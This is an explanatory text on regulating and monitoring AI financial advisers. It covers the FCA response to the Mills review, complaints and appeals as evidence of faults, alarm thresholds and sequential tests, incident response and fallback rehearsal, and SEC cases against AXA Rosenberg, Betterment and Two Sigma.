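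Six days later Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator was building six of the seven Mills recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes doesn't identify the seventh. She asked chatbot providers for clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline. The FCA also published examples of good practice for the firms it regulates. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes these examples as creating no new expectations.

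FCA guidance in November went further for AI agents that move money or arrange borrowing. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a company may need authorisation for such activities even if it calls itself a technology provider, and that the FCA will intervene if necessary. The position remains less certain for chatbots that only discuss pensions. The FCA believes people who use them aren't receiving regulated advice, but Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, while accepting that the legal complications are real.

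### For and against extending regulation

The main argument for extending regulation is that a personal recommendation can do the same harm whoever makes it. Mills notes that general-purpose models may give highly personal recommendations while regulated firms face restrictions on similar support. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, wants equal rules for both, according to Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Its members would benefit from tighter rules on their competitors, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. The evidence that people can't judge the quality of advice also weakens the case for relying on disclaimers, which can correct a false belief about compensation but can't help someone recognise a bad recommendation.

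The main argument against this is that it could reduce access to help. Only about 9% of UK adults get traditional financial advice in a year. If every personal answer about money required a full suitability assessment, providers might make their chatbots refuse such questions, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose help that is often better than none. The boundary would also be hard to draw for a tool that answers questions about anything. Mills notes that consumer protection law may already provide redress in some cases, but the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, has found that how well that law works can depend on the context.

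A narrower rule would avoid much of this conflict. The case for regulation is strongest when a provider earns money from the product its chatbot recommends, because the user can't see the incentive and the provider has a reason to take advantage of that. The Treasury can already bring specific activities under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. Rules on paid placement and referral fees would still let a chatbot explain how pensions work.

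Mills would base intervention on evidence, including observed consumer harm. But people who lose money after following a general-purpose chatbot have no ombudsman to complain to, so much of the harm will go unrecorded. Debt advisers told his review about clients who had arrived with incorrect information from such tools, and Mills warns that wrong information can keep influencing people even after someone corrects it. Advice charities could record these cases in a common format, which would give the FCA some of the evidence it lacks.

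### Complaints and appeals as monitoring data

An institution that accepts complaints can use them to find faults that its own tests missed. Staff should link each complaint to the original recommendation in the log, along with the model version, the fact in dispute and the result. They can then look for other people affected by the same fault. Suppose a 61-year-old member of the invented pension scheme complains that its adviser gave her the wrong contribution limit. Staff search the log for members aged 60 to 63 who asked the same version about limits. They find 300 conversations and correct the 210 that gave the wrong figure.

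The content of complaints is much more informative than their number. Complaints about sound advice will rise after shares fall by 20%. AI also affects the number. Mills reports that it already helps some people write clearer complaints but fills other complaints with irrelevant legal arguments. Counting only the complaints that staff uphold reduces both problems, provided those staff don't report to the adviser's owner.

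Many people with good grounds to appeal don't do so. Suppose the lender in the earlier fairness example handles a month's appeals, then checks 400 randomly chosen refusals from each group for errors such as a misread income.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| Appealed | 135 (5%) | 26 (2%) |
| Appeals upheld | 27 | 8 |
| Errors in 400 random refusals | 16 (4%) | 32 (8%) |
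| Estimated errors among all refusals | 108 | 104 |
| Share of errors corrected on appeal | 25% | 8% |

The random check shows that errors are twice as common in group B as in group A, but group B's members seldom appeal, so successful appeals alone make group A's problem look bigger. People in group B may not understand the notice, may expect to lose, or may have found a more expensive loan elsewhere. The lender could try a plainer notice or let people appeal by phone, and see whether the appeal rate rises from 8%.

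Some people will never complain, however easy it is. A 25-year-old whose adviser keeps her savings in cash sees a balance that never falls, and may not learn for decades what this cost her. A borrower who should have been refused a loan is unlikely to object to getting it. Someone who doesn't apply because a chatbot talked them out of it has no refusal to appeal. An institution can find these people only by reviewing cases in which nobody complained.

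## Setting alarms and acting on them

Complaints, benchmarks and repayment records protect people only if someone acts on them. An alarm threshold is a value of a monitored measure that triggers a specified action. The institution sets the threshold in advance so that a manager who wants to keep the system running can't explain away a bad result.

### What each alarm needs

Besides the threshold, each alarm needs a person who must respond, a deadline and an action. The action can be to investigate, to send every case to human review, to return to the previous version, or to stop the system. The invented pension scheme and lender might start with these alarms:

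| Measure | Threshold | Who responds | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme: wrong tax limit that recurs when staff repeat the question | One case | Head of member services | Same day | Stop answering questions about limits |
| Scheme: hard-rule failures in the quarterly benchmark | 19 of 400 | Head of member services | Two working days | Send every recommendation to human review |
| Scheme: paired comparison after an update | Significantly more failures | Head of member services | One working day | Return to the previous version |
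| Lender: applications with no job length | 10% in a day | Head of consumer lending | Same day | Send those applications to loan officers |
| Lender: missed payments by month 3 | A sequential test reaches 20 (explained below) | Head of consumer lending | Two weeks | Investigate |
| Both: a change to the model or its settings that nobody approved | Any | System's owner | One hour | Stop |

The software should alert the reviewer at the same time as the owner. If the owner misses the deadline, the reviewer takes the action.

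### Faults that need only one case

Some faults justify action after a single confirmed case. If the adviser moves a member's money without her consent or shows her another member's records, the scheme doesn't need to estimate a failure rate before stopping the adviser.

The list of such faults has to be short. At the earlier benchmark's failure rate, about 340 of the scheme's 20,000 recommendations a year would break a hard rule, or more than one per working day. If the scheme stopped its adviser after every breach, the adviser would hardly ever be running. Staff can instead repeat the failed question 20 times. If the adviser gives the wrong limit in 19 of the replies, every member who asks is likely to hear it, so the scheme should act that day. If it gives the wrong limit only once, staff should add the failure to the monthly count.

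### Letting costs set the threshold

For a fault that shows up as a rate, the threshold for acting depends on the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault. If an action costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* when the fault is real, it is worth taking when the probability that the fault is real exceeds *C*/*L*.

Sending every recommendation to a qualified person for a week costs the scheme about $19,000, for 385 cases at $50 each. The earlier fault that steered 100 members into cash cost those members $150,000 in its first year. The scheme should therefore start this review when the chance of such a fault exceeds about 13%.

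To turn that into a number of failures, suppose a sound version averages 12 failures in 400 cases, a faulty one averages 24, and staff guess that such a fault appears in one of every 20 quarters. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault is then 8% after 18 failures and 15% after 19, so the alarm should be set at 19. A sound version would reach 19 failures about 3.5% of the time, and a faulty one would stay below 19 about 12% of the time.

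If the fault would cost $1.5 million, the threshold falls to 16 failures, and a sound version would set off a false alarm about 15% of the time. The threshold depends less on the guess about how often faults appear. Doubling that guess lowers the original threshold only from 19 to 18.

### False alarms from repeated looks

A small chance of a false alarm adds up when staff keep looking. Suppose the scheme's reviewer grades 100 live recommendations a month and tolerates a failure rate of 2%. If the true rate is 2%, five or more will fail in about 5% of months, so an alarm at five failures seems strict. But over 12 independent months, the chance of at least one false alarm is

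1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

With ten such measures, the scheme runs 120 tests a year and should expect an average of six false alarms. That average holds even if the measures rise and fall together, although the alarms then tend to come in clusters. After investigating several false alarms, staff will probably take less care over the next one.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated three years of monthly checks on a loan model whose accuracy never changed. In only 14–18% of runs, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in all 36 months.

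The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. For 12 looks, that leaves about 0.4% each, which here raises the alarm threshold from five failures in a month to seven. In Xu's simulation, intervals adjusted this way for 36 looks contained the true value at every look in 94–96% of runs, but they were half to two-thirds wider, and with wider intervals more real faults go undetected.

### A sequential test, step by step

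A sequential test stays valid however often staff look at it. It works like a bet against the claim that the system is sound:

1. Before seeing any results, the scheme states the failure rate it tolerates (2%) and the one it fears (5%).
2. It starts a running total at 1.
3. For each failure, it multiplies the total by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. For each sound recommendation, it multiplies the total by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969.
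4. It raises the alarm if the total ever reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, which equals 1 apart from rounding, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching $20, however long she plays. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the system.

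| Month | Failures in 100 | Month's multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.09 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 6 | 13.1 | 30 |

The sequential test raises the alarm in month 5. A monthly alarm set at five failures would have gone off in month 3, and one set at seven would not have gone off.

### What the guarantee costs in delay

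The next table compares the three rules when a fault is present from the start. The waits for the sequential test are approximate.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at a 2% failure rate | Average wait at 5% | Average wait at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five failures in a month | 46% in a year | 1.8 months | 3.7 months |
| Seven failures in a month | 5% in a year | 4.3 months | 16 months |
| Running total of 20 | At most 5%, ever | 3 months | 20 months |

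The sequential test detects the large fault sooner than the strict monthly test does, but it detects the small fault later. Its guaranteed limit on false alarms also lasts longer, since the strict test's chance of a false alarm grows to about 14% over three years.

A long good period slows the sequential test. After a year with two failures every month, the running total is less than a millionth, and if the failure rate then rose to 5%, the alarm would take nearly another year to trigger. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, shortens this delay by spreading the initial stake over many starting dates, with half on the first, a sixth on the second, a twelfth on the third and so on. For the scheme, the bet that starts in month 13 would raise the alarm after about six months, and the 5% limit on false alarms would still hold.

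One of Xu's tests gives each starting month a full stake. It reacts faster but has a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. When Xu simulated 12-year histories with the model exactly at the limit of what the test tolerates, the test raised a false alarm in 49–58% of them. Farran's method and this one can both use a threshold of 20, so an institution buying monitoring software should ask which guarantee the software provides.

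Sequential tests don't always beat older methods. In 10,000 simulated runs, Farran's detector raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected an abrupt change after an average of 77 observations, or 1,919 when the change at first affected only some kinds of input. ADWIN, an older detector, raised false alarms in only 0.9% of runs and detected the two kinds of change after 27 and 115 observations, respectively. Farran points out that ADWIN's guarantee covers one window of data at a time, so its false alarms could build up over a longer period. Four of the other six detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of runs.

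Xu also found long delays. When a model's calibration slope fell from 1 to 0.55, a severe fault, a sequential test took a median of 45 months to detect it, compared with 16 for a conventional control chart. But the chart also raised an alarm in about 81% of runs in which only the overall level of risk had changed, a fault the lender could fix by recalibrating. Among runs in which a fall in the slope from 1 to 0.9 was detected, the median wait was 26 months with 2,000 loans and two months with 50,000.

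The case for sequential tests is stronger where the usual alternative is a simple test on recent data. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied how to monitor language models that other language models grade, a setup the pension scheme might use. It reports that when nothing had changed, a rolling test, which it calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test did so in about 3%.

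### When the guarantee fails

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the data meet the test's assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a sequential monitor to decide when to adjust forecasting models. On artificial data that met its assumptions, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On five real data streams with no planted faults, it raised an alarm in every one of 135 runs, whereas a 5% limit implies about seven. Successive errors in the real data were probably related, though some of the data may also have changed.

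The automatic response to the alarms did more harm than the alarms themselves. Each alarm made the system adapt faster and reset part of what it had learned. During one episode, repeated alarms caused a spike in error 12 times as large as the one that occurred without the monitor.

A lender's data can violate the same kind of assumption, because a factory closure may cause many borrowers to miss payments at once. Before relying on a sequential test, staff should run it on two or three past years in which they found no fault and count the alarms. They should also automate only responses they can easily reverse. Sending cases to a person is usually safe, but retraining the model after every alarm is not reliably so.

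### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the scheme's benchmark reaches 19 failures, and staff find that an update has been steering some members into cash. They first copy the logs, the model's version label, its instructions and its fund documents, because a hurried repair could overwrite this evidence.

Next, staff look for everyone affected. They take the 5,000 conversations since the update, rerun them on the previous version, and pick out members for whom the new version recommended a far lower share in equities. Small differences may be chance, so a person reads the borderline cases. Staff also check a sample from the month before the update, in case the fault began earlier. The search has to include members who have since left the plan.

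Members who received the bad advice but didn't follow it need only a correction. For those who followed it, the scheme uses actual returns to compare what they have with what they would have had with the right advice. Suppose a member held $50,000 in cash for three months while cash returned 0.5% and the recommended mix returned 6%. The scheme owes her $2,750. If the mix had instead fallen by 3%, the mistake would have left her $1,750 better off. The scheme shouldn't subtract such gains from what it owes other members, because the gains don't compensate them for their losses.

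If the lender wrongly refused an applicant who has since borrowed elsewhere, it should offer to cover the extra interest, about $1,400 in the earlier example. If a wrong approval led to a default, the lender should ask the credit bureau to correct the record.

The institution should tell customers what went wrong and between which dates, what they need to do, and how to dispute the amount of compensation offered. Duties to notify regulators vary by country and type of institution, so a lawyer should prepare the list of contacts and deadlines beforehand. If the total loss is still unknown, the institution should say so in an early notice rather than wait months to send a complete one, because customers may be making further decisions based on the bad advice.

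Before the adviser is restarted, someone who didn't make the repair runs all the reference cases again, along with the cases that failed and new ones like them. The scheme can then restore the adviser for a tenth of its members and grade a sample of the replies they receive before restoring it for everyone.

### Rehearsing the fallback

An institution can't safely stop its AI adviser unless something else can do the work. Two loan officers spending five minutes on each application can handle 168 of the lender's 476 daily applications, so the backlog would grow by 308 a day. A manager who discovers this during an emergency will be tempted to keep using a faulty score.

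Returning to the previous version can also fail. The old score may need a field that the application form no longer collects. The pension scheme's old version may be out of date or no longer available. The only person who can switch versions may be on holiday.

A rehearsal reveals such problems while the system is still working properly. Twice a year, the lender could switch to its fallback for half a day without warning most of the staff, and record how long the switch takes, how many applications wait overnight and whether the log still works. If two officers can't keep up, the lender might plan for them to handle urgent applications first during a stoppage and tell other applicants to expect a decision in ten days. The pension scheme could direct members to its default fund and reserve its staff for people about to retire or transfer money.

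### AXA Rosenberg: the threshold existed

In three cases brought by the SEC, the US investment regulator, firms were slow to correct faults in automated investing. All three firms settled. The cases didn't involve language models, but the same management failures could occur with any AI adviser.

AXA Rosenberg managed institutions' money with a computer model that chose shares largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) explains that programmers linked a new risk component to the software that built portfolios, and that nobody independent had checked their work. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. A risk of 8% written as 0.08 would count for a hundredth of its size. As a result, the model gave too little weight to risks shared by whole industries or countries.

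| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The error enters the live model |
| June 2009 | An employee finds it and urges an immediate repair, but a senior official orders silence and delay |
| September 2009 | A second team, prompted by clients' complaints, learns of the error, and a committee approves a repair without all its members knowing what it is for |
| October 2009 | The official tells the board he is "not aware of significant" mistakes |
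| November 2009 | An employee tells the chief executive |
| March 31, 2010 | The firm tells the SEC, whose examiners have arrived that day |
| April 15, 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The firm's written policy required staff to report any control failure that caused an actual loss of $25,000, or a potential loss of $100,000, to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. The average loss per affected portfolio was about $357,000, about 14 times the $25,000 threshold. Yet staff made only rudimentary estimates of the error's effect.

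The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) identifies the official as the firm's co-founder and chairman, who owned or controlled 21% of it. Only he and a small group had full access to the code. Anyone at the June meetings could have told the chief executive, but they would have had to defy the chairman. The SEC (2012) credited one executive who had argued for telling the chief executive.

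Under the alarm procedure above, a reviewer outside Rosenberg's control would have received the alert at the same time as the owner. But that helps only if a test raises an alarm. A sensitivity test might have raised one by doubling the risk assigned to oil companies and checking whether the model bought fewer of their shares.

An independent firm estimated each client's monthly losses from the risk the error had added and the returns on that risk, assuming the missing money would have stayed invested. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay clients in full and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to the SEC (2011). Neither he nor the firm admitted or denied the findings.

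### Betterment: small losses in many accounts

Betterment, a robo-adviser, offered to sell clients' investments that had fallen in value and buy similar ones, so that clients could use the losses to reduce their tax. It had promised daily attention, but in January 2016 it began scanning accounts only every other day because of limits on trading volume. Financial Planning reports that daily scans resumed in April 2019, and that the less frequent scans had cost 25,000 accounts $1.9 million in tax benefits. The average loss was about $76 per account, too little for most clients to notice.

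Betterment made this change itself, so on the first day its staff could have corrected the description given to clients. The coding errors were harder to see. One stopped the service for about 150 accounts from April 2016, and *Better Meant Than Delivered*, by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, says Betterment discovered it only after an outside organisation inquired in January 2019. Financial Planning says two coding errors cost $1 million across about 700 accounts, whereas Norris McLaughlin attributes a $1 million loss to limits on the service that Betterment hadn't disclosed.

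Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty and compensate affected clients, according to the SEC (2023). Betterment (2023) said the problems involved less than 1% of the losses the service had harvested for tax purposes. That percentage is a poor measure of the effect on an account that the service skipped for nearly three years. Comparing the number of accounts scanned each day with the number enrolled would have revealed both the missed days and the skipped accounts, without the need for a statistical threshold.

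### Two Sigma: a known weakness with no deadline

Employees at the hedge fund manager Two Sigma had identified weaknesses in some of its investment models by March 2019, according to the SEC (2025). They warned senior management about staff access to the models, but management delayed effective safeguards. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes to model settings, which affected 14 live trading models. The law firm Carlton Fields reports that some clients lost about $165 million while others gained more than $400 million.

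Two Sigma repaid the $165 million, although the gains across all clients exceeded the losses. It also agreed to $90 million in penalties, which also covered a violation of a whistleblower protection rule. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the firm neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Senior managers could have prevented the loss in 2019 by restricting who could change the settings. An alarm based only on performance might have taken years to distinguish the effects of the changes from ordinary market movements, and the clients who gained had no reason to complain. Comparing the live settings with the approved ones every night would have caught the first unauthorised change within a day. Managers should also have treated the employees' warning like an alarm and given a named person a deadline to fix the weakness or switch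 off the affected models.
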